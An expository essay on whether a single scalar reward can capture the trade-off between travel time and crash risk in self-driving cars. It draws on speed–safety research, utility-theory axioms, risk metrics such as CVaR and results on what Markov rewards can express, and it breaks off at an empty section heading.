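# Whether One Number Can Express the Trade-off Between Speed and Safety in Self-Driving Cars

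## What a driving reward is and what it has to weigh

In a self-driving car, software chooses the speed and the steering. Engineers often build that software by optimisation. They write down an objective, which measures how well a trip went, and a computer searches for the way of driving that scores best. The objective has to cover both speed and safety, because no way of driving gives the most of both. A car can avoid all risk of causing a collision only by staying parked, so getting passengers anywhere means accepting some chance of hurting somebody. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) make a similar point in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, noting that risk rises as soon as a vehicle starts moving, yet the objective must favour movement.

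Human drivers trade speed against safety without writing the trade-off down, but an engineer who optimises a car's driving has to build it into the objective. The usual objective is a single number that adds up the benefits and drawbacks of a trip. It subtracts one amount for a crash and another for a minute's delay, and the ratio between them determines how much risk the finished car will take to save a minute, even if nobody chose that ratio deliberately. It is an open question whether a single number can express how much risk of injury people accept to save time.

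### Reward and return

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software improves by trial and error on numerical feedback. At each moment the car is in a *state*: its own position and speed, the positions of other road users, the colour of the traffic light. It takes an *action*, such as braking gently, and a new state follows. A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the car chooses an action in each state (formally, it gives each state a probability distribution over actions). The *reward* is a single number for each step, which depends on the state, the action and the state that follows. The whole record of a trip is a trajectory, τ, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along it:

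G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … , up to the last step.

The same policy produces different trips on different days, because the weather and the pedestrians differ. Its score is therefore the expected return, the average over all the trips it might produce, each in proportion to its probability:

J(π) = E[G(τ)].

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out these definitions and notes that related fields use the same objects under other names. Planning and control engineers minimise a cost, which is the return with its sign reversed. Utility theorists call G a utility function. So the problem also arises for cars that learn nothing, if their planner minimises a cost.

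The expectation puts crashes and delays on one scale. If a crash subtracts five million points and happens on one trip in a million, it lowers J by five points, as much as a delay that subtracts five points on every trip. The reward hypothesis is the claim that sums of this kind can capture every goal a person might have, and it needs a separate argument.

A single number can reflect many concerns. Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and various effects on people outside the car. A multi-attribute utility function combines all of these measurements into one number, so the designer has to decide how to combine them before learning starts. A multi-objective reward keeps them in a list, with minutes in one place and risk in another, and can leave that decision until afterwards. Knox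 and colleagues suggest this might be useful for fuel, because petrol prices change and an engineer can re-weight a separate fuel term without retraining the car. But this mostly postpones the choice. If one policy is quicker and another is safer, the list does not rank them, and the car still has to follow one of them.

The single number does not have to be a weighted sum. In most driving rewards, the designer measures each attribute, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results. But a reward could instead count a trip as a success only if the car arrives *and* hits nothing, which, as Knox and colleagues observe, may not fit a linear sum. An objection to weighted sums is therefore not necessarily an objection to single numbers.

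Even one attribute can be hard to measure well. If progress means the share of the route the car has covered, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same, on average, as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before departure. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their own commutes, as presumably would most commuters. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the problem is in how progress is measured.

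### How risk grows with speed

Time and injury are the two attributes that matter most here, and speed connects them, partly through simple physics. The mathematics magazine Chalkdust's *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong* gives the formula behind the official British stopping distances: at v miles per hour, a car travels v feet while the driver reacts and another v²/20 feet while braking. That is about 17 metres at 40 km/h, 24 metres at 50 and 33 metres at 60. The AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026) notes that the official figures have not changed since the 1960s, so how they grow with speed is more useful than the distances themselves. Impact energy, like braking distance, grows with the square of speed, so a car at 60 km/h carries 2.25 times the energy of the same car at 40.

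These effects compound. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 24 metres ahead. By the formula, a car at 50 km/h just stops in time, and a car at 40 stops with about seven metres to spare. A car at 60 hits the pedestrian at roughly 38 km/h, if its brakes slow it evenly. A Toronto study, *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, cites a meta-analysis that puts a pedestrian's risk of death at 5 percent for an impact at about 30 km/h. It also cites higher estimates, in which one pedestrian in ten dies at 30 km/h, half die at 40 to 45, and more than four in five die at 50. The estimates differ, but an extra 10 km/h on the approach plainly can turn a near miss into a probable serious injury.

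For whole roads, as opposed to single encounters, researchers mostly use the *power model* of the Swedish traffic researcher Göran Nilsson. If the mean speed of traffic changes from V₀ to V₁, the number of accidents changes from Y₀ to

Y₁ = Y₀ × (V₁/V₀)ᵏ,

with a different exponent k for each severity. At k = 4, a rise of 10 percent in mean speed brings about 46 percent more accidents of that kind. Nilsson argued from physics for exponents of 2 for all injury accidents, 3 for those with fatal or serious injuries and 4 for fatal ones. In his thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (2004), he tested the model across roads and found support for it on fatal accidents, injury accidents and the number of injured, though not on every count.

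Later work has estimated the exponents from data. The most recent exponents by road type come from a 2009 report by the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik, *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, which drew on 526 estimates from 115 studies. Elvik's *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model* (2013) lists these exponents with their 95 percent confidence intervals. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (2019), by Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, used only studies with data from after 2000 and did not split the results by road type.

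| | Elvik: rural roads and motorways | Elvik: urban and residential roads | Elvik and colleagues: all roads, newer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4.6 (4.0 to 5.2) | 3.0 (−0.5 to 6.5) | 5.5 |
| Seriously injured people | 3.5 (0.5 to 5.5) | 2.0 (0.8 to 3.2) | no estimate |
| Slightly injured people | 1.4 (0.5 to 2.3) | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.3) | no estimate |
| Injury accidents | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.3) | 1.2 (0.7 to 1.7) | 3.9 |

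Deaths rise with speed far more steeply than slight injuries do, so faster traffic has more accidents, and a larger share of them are severe. The figure for urban deaths is very uncertain. Its interval by itself even allows for mean speed having no effect on deaths in cities, which is hard to reconcile with the physics. The newer value of 5.5 is based on only 18 estimates, and other ways of averaging them give values from 4.4 to 5.4. An exponent of about 4 for deaths is a reasonable middle value, but the evidence doesn't support a second digit.

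The shape of the curve is also somewhat uncertain. Under the power model, slowing from 20 to 15 km/h prevents the same share of fatal accidents as slowing from 100 to 75 km/h. Elvik finds this implausible because few accidents at 20 km/h are fatal. He proposes an exponential curve instead, in which the effect depends on the change in traffic speed in km/h rather than the ratio of the new speed to the old. Both curves fit the data very well.

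A more serious worry here is that all of these numbers come from human drivers and, as Fondzenyuy (2025) notes, from high-income countries. They also mostly describe the mean speed of traffic, whereas a driving reward governs one car. For individual cars, Elvik and colleagues re-analysed three Australian studies that compared the speeds of cars in crashes with the speeds of other cars. They found the same shape of curve, with an exponent for accident involvement of 2.3 or 3.5 depending on how they weighted the data. Those studies did not control for who was driving, so part of the effect may be due to reckless drivers rather than speed. *Investigating speed-safety association* summarises some early research that found a U-shaped curve, with more accidents among cars that went much faster or much slower than the rest. If that holds, a very cautious car in fast traffic gains less safety than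 the power model implies.

An automated car could have fewer accidents than a human driver at every speed, and its accident risk could also respond differently to a change of speed. Reaction time is one reason to expect both. The official stopping distances assume that the driver reacts in 0.67 seconds, but the Transport Research Laboratory, in evidence that the road safety charity Brake published in *Stopping distances*, puts the human average at 1.5 seconds. Software that reacted faster would shorten the distance the car travels before braking, but not the braking distance. Even so, Elvik and colleagues suggest that safety systems may *strengthen* the relationship between speed and accidents. A driver in an older car might have crashed at both 50 and 55 km/h, while the same driver with stability control and brake assistance might avoid the crash at 50 but not at 55. This is a conjecture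 based on a handful of data points. If it carries over to automated cars, they might be much safer than human drivers and yet lose a larger share of their safety with each extra km/h.

### A 10 km trip

This example of the trade-off uses illustrative numbers that describe no real city or vehicle. A car makes a 10 km trip at a constant 40, 50 or 60 km/h, which takes 15, 12 or 10 minutes. At 40 km/h, such driving causes 4 deaths per billion kilometres, counting everyone on the road, and deaths per kilometre rise with the fourth power of speed. A hundred million trips add up to a billion kilometres, so the death rate per billion kilometres is also the expected number of deaths per hundred million trips. The columns for exponents 3 and 5.5 show how much the results depend on the choice of exponent.

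| Speed | Time per trip | Deaths per 100 million trips, exponent 4 | With exponent 3 | With exponent 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 15 min | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 km/h | 12 min | 9.8 | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| 60 km/h | 10 min | 20.3 | 13.5 | 37.2 |

(The exponential curve, with the coefficient of 0.08 that Elvik and colleagues recommend for deaths, gives 8.9 and 19.8, very close to the exponent of 4.)

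Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves three minutes a trip, or 5 million hours over the hundred million trips, and adds about 5.8 deaths. That is one death for every 870,000 hours saved. Going from 50 to 60 saves only two minutes a trip and adds about 10.5 deaths, or one for every 320,000 hours. The simplest objective for the car subtracts one point for each minute and C points for each death. The best speed then depends only on C. Dividing C by 60 gives the *exchange rate*, the hours of travel time that count as equal in value to one expected death. The best of the three speeds is 40 km/h if the exchange rate is above 870,000 hours, 50 if it is between 320,000 and 870,000, and 60 if it is below 320,000.

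Even at 60 km/h, the chance that a trip kills anybody is about one in five million, so a million recorded trips at that speed would most likely include no deaths. A policy's average return over those trips would then reflect only the time saved. The engineer has to estimate the expected deaths with a model of risk and deliberately add them to the return.

The example is unfair to slow driving in at least one respect, because real city trips include junctions and queues, so a higher top speed saves less time than the table implies. A thematic report on road safety, *Speed and Speeding* (2026), puts the average effect of city-wide 30 km/h limits at 37 percent fewer deaths, with hardly any change in travel times. That may be somewhat optimistic, since Ambros, Šípek and colleagues, in *Exploring the heterogeneity in impacts of 30 km/h speed interventions*, suspect that earlier reviews overstated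 some of the benefits of such measures. The example also leaves out injuries, comfort and fuel, because the argument needs only the trade-off between less time and more deaths.

### Three separate questions

Choosing a value for C assumes that a single number can express the trade-off between speed and safety, and there are different kinds of reasons to doubt that.

One question is whether a suitable number exists. The simple objective above assumes that some quantity of saved minutes, spread over enough trips, balances one death. A person might reject that assumption outright, or accept it for small risks but not for large ones. The question is then whether *any* function from trips to numbers, however complicated, has an expected value that ranks policies as this person does on reflection.

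Even if a reward function can express the trade-off between speed and safety, somebody still has to find it, and a proof that it exists need not include any usable figures. The evidence would have to come from valuations, such as what people pay for time and for safety, or from how people drive and which trips they say they prefer. Either source might be misleading. For example, a driver who goes at 60 km/h may accept the extra risk, or may not know how large it is.

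Designers must also decide whose preferences the number should express. In the example, the passenger saves the minutes, while part of the risk falls on pedestrians who get nothing from the trip. Elvik concluded in a 2009 report that roads need speed limits because drivers' free choice of speed is not good enough, which implies that the driver should not settle the matter alone. Even if two passengers each had a definite exchange rate between time and risk, and researchers measured both without error, the car could still pass the pedestrian at only one speed.

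## When a preference can be written as one number

Much of reinforcement learning assumes that a single number is enough to express a goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption as the *reward hypothesis*, in 2004 according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. Sutton's claim is that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as maximization" of the expected sum of a scalar reward. For a car, this would mean that whatever a person thinks about time and injury, some reward function always gives a higher expected return to the driving that person considers better.

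*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising reward "is enough to drive behaviour that exhibits most if not all abilities" that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. This is a bolder claim than Sutton's hypothesis, but it concerns how capable a reward-maximising system could become. A car could learn to drive very well this way and still give the wrong weight to saving a minute, so of the two, only Sutton's hypothesis matters for the trade-off between speed and safety.

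Sutton's wording is informal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states the hypothesis formally and proves when it holds. The paper treats a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over possible histories, which for a car are possible trips. The hypothesis holds for a person if and only if their preferences satisfy five consistency conditions. Four are the axioms of utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and the fifth concerns time. We can therefore test whether one number can express the trade-off by asking whether a reasonable person's views about speed and safety would satisfy all five.

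### Four axioms, and how they produce numbers

Every policy amounts to a gamble, here meaning a list of possible trips with a probability for each. In the 10 km example, driving at 60 km/h gives about a one in five million chance of killing somebody, and otherwise a ten-minute trip.

*Completeness* means that for any two gambles, the person either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. A passenger with complete preferences must be able to compare the 40 km/h policy with the 50 km/h policy, even if they judge the two equally good.

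*Transitivity* means, for example, that if 40 km/h is at least as good as 50, and 50 is at least as good as 60, then 40 is at least as good as 60.

*Continuity* requires preferences to have break-even points. Suppose a passenger prefers a ten-minute trip to a fifteen-minute trip, and prefers either to a trip that kills somebody. There must then be some probability of death, possibly very small, at which the risky ten-minute trip is exactly as good to the passenger as the safe fifteen-minute trip.

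*Independence* means that giving two gambles the same chance of being replaced by the same third outcome does not change which gamble is better. Suppose a passenger prefers the coast road to the motorway, then learns that a storm is equally likely to cancel the trip on either road. The passenger should still prefer the coast road.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms has a utility function, which assigns each trip a number so that the better of two gambles always has the higher expected utility. The break-even points determine these numbers. Suppose a safe ten-minute trip has a utility of 1 and a fatal trip has a utility of 0. If the passenger is indifferent between a safe fifteen-minute trip and a ten-minute trip with a 1 in 6 million chance of death, the fifteen-minute trip has a utility of 1 − 1/6,000,000. If the passenger is also indifferent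 between a safe twelve-minute trip and a ten-minute trip with a 1 in 15 million chance of death, the twelve-minute trip has a utility of 1 − 1/15,000,000. In both cases, each extra minute lowers utility by 1/30,000,000. Death lowers it by 1, as much as 30 million extra minutes would at that rate, so the passenger's exchange rate is 500,000 hours per death.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, and any other pair would do as long as the better trip gets the larger number. The ratio between how much a death lowers a trip's number and how much an extra minute lowers it stays the same. People who obey the axioms therefore already have an exchange rate between deaths and minutes, whether or not they could state it, so engineers are not imposing it on them as an extra assumption. For some of them, the rate may vary with the length of the trip.

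Independence extends these numbers to complicated policies. A policy might usually take twelve minutes, sometimes take fifteen, and very occasionally kill somebody. We can replace each possible trip with the equally good gamble between the ten-minute trip and the fatal trip. By independence, no replacement makes the policy better or worse. The result is a single gamble between those two trips, and the policy's expected utility is the probability of the ten-minute trip in that gamble. In the 10 km example, with an exchange rate of 500,000 hours, travel time plus the risk of death converted to minutes comes to about 16.2 minutes at 40 km/h, 14.9 at 50 and 16.1 at 60, so this passenger should want the car to drive at 50.

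### From whole trips to single steps

Utility theory assigns a value to a whole trip, whereas a reward function assigns a number to each step. We can get a reward function from a utility function by defining the reward for each step as the amount by which it changes the utility of the trip so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole trip, so the four axioms are already enough for a weak version of the reward hypothesis. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened since departure. Bowling and colleagues wanted to find the conditions for a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step and is the kind that standard learning algorithms use.

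The added condition is *temporal γ-indifference*. In its simplest case, a person chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, heads means a one-minute wait at a red light followed by a pleasant quick trip, and tails means a miserable slow trip with no wait. The second is the same except that the wait comes before the slow trip instead of the quick one. Both tosses give a 50% chance of each trip and a 50% chance of the wait. A person who meets the condition is indifferent between the tosses, because they find the wait equally annoying before either trip.

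In terms of utilities, the indifference is

½u(t, then g) + ½u(h) = ½u(t, then h) + ½u(g).

Let h be the empty trip, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to zero. The equation becomes u(t, then g) = u(t) + u(g). If u(t) is the reward for step t, then the utility of a trip is the reward for its first step plus the utility of the rest. Repeating this step by step until the trip ends shows that the trip's utility is the sum of its step rewards, which engineers call the return.

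In the general version, a step can also shrink the importance of everything after it by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

u(t, then g) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(g).

Preferences satisfy the four axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there is a Markov reward whose expected, suitably discounted sum ranks all gambles in the order of those preferences. The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor.

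The discount factor γ is part of the preference, so the engineer is not free to set it for convenience. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, remark that practitioners typically set γ to 0.9 or more. Suppose a car takes ten steps per second with γ = 0.99 at each. A death five minutes ahead is then 3,000 steps away and counts for less than a ten-trillionth of a death now, which is a preference nobody has. The car would still brake for a pedestrian directly in front of it, but it would almost ignore risks near the end of the trip when choosing a route. For trips that finish, γ = 1 seems to be the only sensible value, and it makes the return a plain sum of the rewards.

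Temporal indifference can fail in ordinary life because the value of a minute can depend on the rest of the trip. For a passenger with a train to catch, a minute's wait doesn't matter if there are ten minutes to spare or the train has already gone, but it matters a great deal if the car would otherwise have arrived just in time. Including the clock and the train's departure time in the state fixes this, because the reward for arriving can then depend on them. Bowling and colleagues suggest the same kind of fix for a risk-averse preference that depends on the past.

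The theorem also extends to preferences about things the machine cannot observe. This is useful for self-driving cars because a car cannot deduct points for clipping a cyclist if it doesn't register the contact, but the designer can deduct them using the police report.

None of this looks like a serious obstacle for time and safety, since minutes and injuries can reasonably be added up over a trip. The main disagreements are about the four older axioms.

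### Options that may not be comparable

Some people would say that they cannot tell whether the 40 km/h policy or the 50 km/h policy is better. They might mean that they are indifferent, in which case their preferences are still complete. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have argued that people who say this are sometimes not indifferent, often using examples such as a choice between a career in law and one in music.

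Suppose a passenger judges neither the 40 km/h policy nor the 50 km/h policy to be better. Then a software update makes the 50 km/h policy one second faster per trip, with no change in risk. The updated policy is better than the old 50 km/h policy, so if the old one was exactly as good as driving at 40, the updated one must be better than driving at 40. But the passenger still cannot say whether it is. The two original policies were therefore not equally good, and since neither was better, completeness is false for this passenger. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*. Raz concludes that such options are incomparable, while Chang thinks they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par", but completeness fails on either view.

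Suppose a passenger in the 10 km example has no exact exchange rate, only a range from 400,000 to 1,000,000 hours per death, and ranks one policy above another only if it is better at every rate in the range. The passenger then ranks driving at 50 above driving at 60, because 50 is better at any rate above about 320,000. But 40 is better than 50 only at rates above about 870,000, which is inside the range, so the passenger does not rank those two. The one-second update moves that threshold by only about 5,000 hours, which leaves it well inside the range, so the passenger still does not rank them.

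The obvious weakness in the argument is that the passenger might have an exact exchange rate and not know it. Someone unsure of their own preferences would be expected to hesitate, and an extra second is too little to resolve the doubt. Hesitation shows incomparability only if it would continue however long they reflected. That is plausible for some people, but it is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate it.

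Choosing an option is different from ranking it above the others. A council that tosses a coin between two designs for a junction has chosen one without judging it to be better. An engineer may still find the whole discussion irrelevant, because the car has to go at some speed, and software that always produces a speed behaves as if it had a complete ranking. If a preference is nothing more than that behaviour, the software's preferences are automatically complete. But an engineer who has to enter a number can pick 600,000 hours from the middle of the range, and it would be a mistake to report afterwards that the passenger prefers 600,000 to 700,000.

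The rejoinder seems right, but it is only a limited objection to using a single number. If anything, it gives the engineer a reason to fix one. A passenger who picks afresh each time might swap the updated 50 km/h policy for the 40 km/h policy, since neither is better, then swap that for the old 50 km/h policy, and end up a second slower with nothing gained. A car with a fixed rate of 600,000 hours never does this, and it never contradicts any ranking the passenger does hold. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, quite generally, there is a utility function that agrees with every definite preference even when the preferences are incomplete. An engineer can therefore build a car around one number despite incomparability, but that number will also imply rankings the person doesn't hold.

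Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) make roughly this complaint in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five conditions, and should ask whether that is appropriate. For example, happiness and justice may be incomparable, and a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure. They borrow Chang's remark that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. They propose being open to other ways of describing goals, not giving up scalar rewards.

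Minutes and deaths have no natural common unit, but a person can still rank driving policies without one. If the rankings satisfy the axioms, the break-even points supply the unit. The only objection to using one number would therefore be a failure to rank the policies, since the lack of a natural unit is not an objection by itself.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that completeness also fails in biology, because organisms in different ecological niches have no common ranking. Grass, for example, is neither better nor worse than grasshoppers. This is true, but it does not carry over well to cars, because two driving policies compete to do the same job on the same road, and the people who commission the car have a purpose to compare them against.

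### Small risks, and the refusal to trade

Passengers' preferences may violate transitivity when each added risk is tiny. In the 10 km example, going from 50 to 51 km/h saves about 14 seconds and adds roughly one chance in 120 million of a death. Most passengers would call the faster trip no worse. They might say the same about going from 51 to 52, and so on up to 60. By transitivity, 60 km/h is then no worse than 50. Yet the ten steps together roughly double the chance of a death, and some of the same passengers would consider 60 clearly worse.

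The natural explanation is that these passengers round a small risk down to zero at each step and notice it only in the total. If so, the mistake is in the rounding, and a careful person would correct it and keep transitivity. An optimiser doesn't round this way unless somebody programs it to, so in this respect using a number improves on intuition.

A more principled objection to continuity comes from people who hold that no saved minute is worth any risk of death, so that there is no break-even point. They prefer a ten-minute trip to a fifteen-minute trip if both are perfectly safe, but prefer the fifteen-minute trip if the faster one carries any extra risk, even one in a trillion. No ordinary utility function can represent this preference. An infinite penalty for death would not help, because every policy that involves driving would then have an expected return of minus infinity, whether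 the driver was careful or drunk.

Giving safety lexical priority over speed is coherent. Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 and obtained utilities that are lists of numbers, the form lexical priority takes. But hardly anyone can live by it. Driving at 40 km/h in the example causes 4 deaths per hundred million trips, and driving more slowly would presumably cause fewer. Someone who gave time no weight against risk would have to accept whatever speed made death least likely, even if the trip took all day, and stay at home whenever the trip's only benefit was to save time. People who drive to a shop ten minutes away, when they could walk there in an hour, seem to accept some risk to save time.

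A single sum of rewards cannot express the weaker claim that risks below some level do not count and risks above it are unacceptable. This claim fits ordinary behaviour better, but it puts a jump at the threshold, and Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a hard limit of this kind can violate both continuity and independence. One number works only for people who think that more risk always needs more compensation, and that the amount needed never jumps to infinity. That is probably most people's considered attitude to the small risks of driving, though the evidence is their behaviour, which may reflect ignorance of the risk.

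### Rare disasters

Independence is the most criticized of the four axioms, and a driving example shows why. A passenger chooses a safe fifteen-minute trip over a ten-minute trip with a 1 in 10 million chance of death. Another time, the passenger must choose between the same two trips the evening before, and the trip will happen only if a friend calls, which has a probability of 1 in 100. The fast option now carries a 1 in a billion chance of death, and the passenger chooses it. Both choices seem natural, but together they violate independence, because the second choice is the first with a 99 percent chance of no trip mixed into both options. The economist Maurice Allais made similar patterns famous with gambles for money, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite his paradox as the reason independence excludes risk-sensitive goals.

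There is a good reply in defense of the axiom. If the friend does ring, the passenger is back in the original situation and will want to switch the car to the slow setting. Bowling and colleagues formulate the idea behind this reply as a separate principle, *sequential consistency*, which requires that the best action after an event not depend on other events that might have happened but didn't. Independence implies this principle, which they consider much harder to reject than independence itself. A car's planner that violates sequential consistency can make a plan at departure and abandon it halfway, although nothing unexpected has happened.

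A strong aversion to disasters need not violate independence. Skalse and Abate compare a certain reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would take the certain 5. A *concave* utility function, which bends downwards, can represent this preference. The square root, for example, gives 2.24 for the certain reward and an average of only 1.66 for the gamble. Similarly, a person who dreads large accidents could count a crash that kills ten people as thirty times as bad as a crash that kills one. Both preferences can be written as the expectation of a single number, so they satisfy the four axioms.

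But a concave function of the return may not be a sum of step rewards. Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of steps identically, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root or the logarithm of another reward's return. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward has already accumulated, which a Markov reward does not take into account. As with the train, the designer can solve this by adding the running total to the state. The proof also covers every conceivable sequence, including ones that could not occur on a road. Skalse and Abate concede that a suitable reward can exist in a particular environment, but object that the designer would need to know that environment in detail and that the reward might produce different behaviour elsewhere.

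If a fleet's objective adds up expected returns over separate trips, a hundred deaths on a hundred unrelated trips count exactly as much as a hundred deaths on one morning from one software fault. Someone who regards the second as worse can still have a utility function, but it has to apply to the whole fleet's record, because no reward for single trips, however concave, can express that preference.

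Engineers often handle rare disasters with a *risk metric*, which summarises a distribution of losses in one number other than the average. A popular one is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). For a chosen fraction α, such as one tenth, the CVaR of a policy is its average loss over the worst α of cases. The related *value at risk* is the loss at which those worst cases begin. CVaR equals the average loss at α = 1 and approaches the worst-case loss as α shrinks towards zero.

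A small example with travel times shows that CVaR violates independence. A bridge is shut one day in four. On the other days, the trip takes 10 minutes. When the bridge is shut, the car can use the main road, which always takes 15 minutes, or a short cut, which takes 10 minutes nine times in ten and 20 minutes otherwise.

| Average time in the worst tenth of cases | Before departure, bridge still uncertain | At the shut bridge |
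|---|---|---|
| Plan to use the main road | 15 min | 15 min |
| Plan to use the short cut | 12.5 min | 20 min |

The short cut looks better before departure, but the main road looks better at the shut bridge. The only change is that a 75 percent chance of an identical 10-minute trip has gone, and by independence that should not reverse the ranking. No utility function can produce this reversal, so no scalar reward can either. The planner also abandons its own plan for no good reason.

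Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, nevertheless recommend a family of metrics that includes CVaR. They think the average is too lax for driving, since a passenger would not be much reassured to hear that the car does not crash on average. They think the worst case is too strict, because a car that had to rule out every crash could never drive. To find something in between, they imagine an agency that requires a deposit to cover the costs a robot may cause, and they ask what rules a sensible deposit would follow. If one robot costs no more than another in every circumstance, it should not need a larger deposit. A guaranteed extra cost should raise the deposit by the same amount, and doubling all costs should double it. Two robots together should need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, and exactly the sum if their costs always rise and fall together.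 Robots with the same distribution of costs should need the same deposit.

These six axioms rule out some common practices, such as adding the variance to the average cost. Majumdar and Pavone describe two controllers under four equally likely conditions, one with costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the other with costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second is never better and sometimes worse, yet it gets the lower, and so better, score (3.44 against 3.75) because its costs vary less. Value at risk also violates the axioms, since it can fail to reflect a 20 percent chance of a cost of ten billion. CVaR satisfies all six, and every metric that does so is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of α.

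The ordinary expected cost also satisfies the six axioms, so they give no reason to abandon it. They also conflict with utility theory in places, since the metric that corresponds to an exponential utility function obeys independence but fails three of the six. Majumdar and Pavone are aware that CVaR can lead to inconsistent plans like the one at the bridge, and they propose applying the metric afresh at each step to the cost of that step plus the risk of what follows. This restores consistency over time but makes the total hard to interpret.

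For the trade-off between speed and safety, the more important limitation is that their scheme starts with costs in money, so someone must price a death and a minute before the metric can be applied. In simple cases, the metric then only changes the price of a death. Suppose a trip always takes t minutes, and a death counts as C minutes and has a probability p smaller than α. The CVaR is then t + pC/α. If α is one hundredth, this is the ordinary expected cost with deaths priced a hundred times higher. An engineer who wants more caution about deaths could get the same result by raising C, without giving up independence.

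### Preferences that no step reward captures

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways for a designer to define a task in a fixed, fully specified environment: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trips. For each, the paper identifies tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Their main counterexample can be restated for driving. A car comes to two crossings in a row and can either wait or go at each. The designer accepts a car that waits at both or one that goes at both, because pedestrians can learn what to expect from either, but doesn't accept a car that waits at one and goes at the other. A Markov reward gives one number for the choice at the first crossing and another for the choice at the second, so the returns of the two consistent policies add up to the same total as the returns of the two mixed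 ones. If both consistent policies are optimal, the mixed ones must be optimal too. In Bowling and colleagues' terms, this preference violates temporal indifference. The solution is again to enlarge the state, this time to record what the car did at the first crossing.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient test for any finite environment, based on linear programming, that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of these sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. But random sets of policies bear little resemblance to what a road safety engineer would ask for, so these shares are little guide to driving. A more worrying result is that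 a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A reward that expresses somebody's wishes in one city may therefore fail to express the same wishes in another.

Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) asks whether several rewards would do better than one. A policy counts as acceptable if its expected total on every reward reaches a threshold. At the two crossings, a pair of rewards can require the car to wait as often at the first as at the second, which admits the consistent policies and excludes those that wait at only one crossing. Miura proved that such rewards exist for any set of non-random acceptable policies, provided the unacceptable policies are also non-random and lead to different behaviour. The difficulty returns if policies can be random, because a car that tosses a coin to choose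 between wait-then-go and go-then-wait also waits equally often at both crossings, and so meets the thresholds even though it is inconsistent on every trip. Several rewards can express more than one can, but Bowling and colleagues point out that goals that need several rewards violate at least one of their axioms.

Skalse and Abate show that for any non-random policy, there is a Markov reward that makes it come out best. The impossibility results arise when the reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly. It is reasonable to want this, because in practice learning rarely finds the perfect policy.

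Their other result applies to a person who compares policies only by expected minutes and expected deaths. If any Markov reward expresses that person's ranking, so does a weighted sum with one point per minute and C points per death, and a more complex reward would do no better. The result does not cover people who also care how minutes and deaths combine within a trip, and it excludes nonlinear rankings, such as one in which each additional expected death is worse than the last.

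### What the axioms leave open

Three people whose exchange rates are one hour, 500,000 hours and a billion hours per death would want the car in the 10 km example to drive at 60, 50 and 40 km/h respectively. All three people's preferences can satisfy every axiom, and Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences that do so can be written as one number. Their theorem gives no grounds for calling a rate of one hour monstrous.

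The proof includes an algorithm for finding the number. It sorts the possible outcomes by preference, then finds each one's break-even point by repeatedly adjusting the probabilities in a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. A computer can do this quickly if somebody answers questions about which gambles they would accept. For driving, these would be questions like "Would you accept a 1 in 4 million chance of killing someone to save five minutes? What about 1 in 8 million?", and probably nobody's intuitions are precise enough to answer them.

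Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have also found that people's choices often break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so inconsistent choices do not show that people's goals are inconsistent. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it makes the engineer's job harder. If choices are an unreliable guide to goals, the engineer cannot simply infer the exchange rate between speed and safety from what people do.

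## Pricing risk and time in the same unit

Governments have to weigh travel time against deaths when they decide whether to widen a road, replace a level crossing or lower a speed limit. Officials in many countries do this by converting both into money, which gives them an exchange rate between hours and lives. An engineer could copy that rate into a car's objective without asking any passenger to compare a 1 in 4 million risk with a 1 in 8 million risk.

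### The price of a small risk

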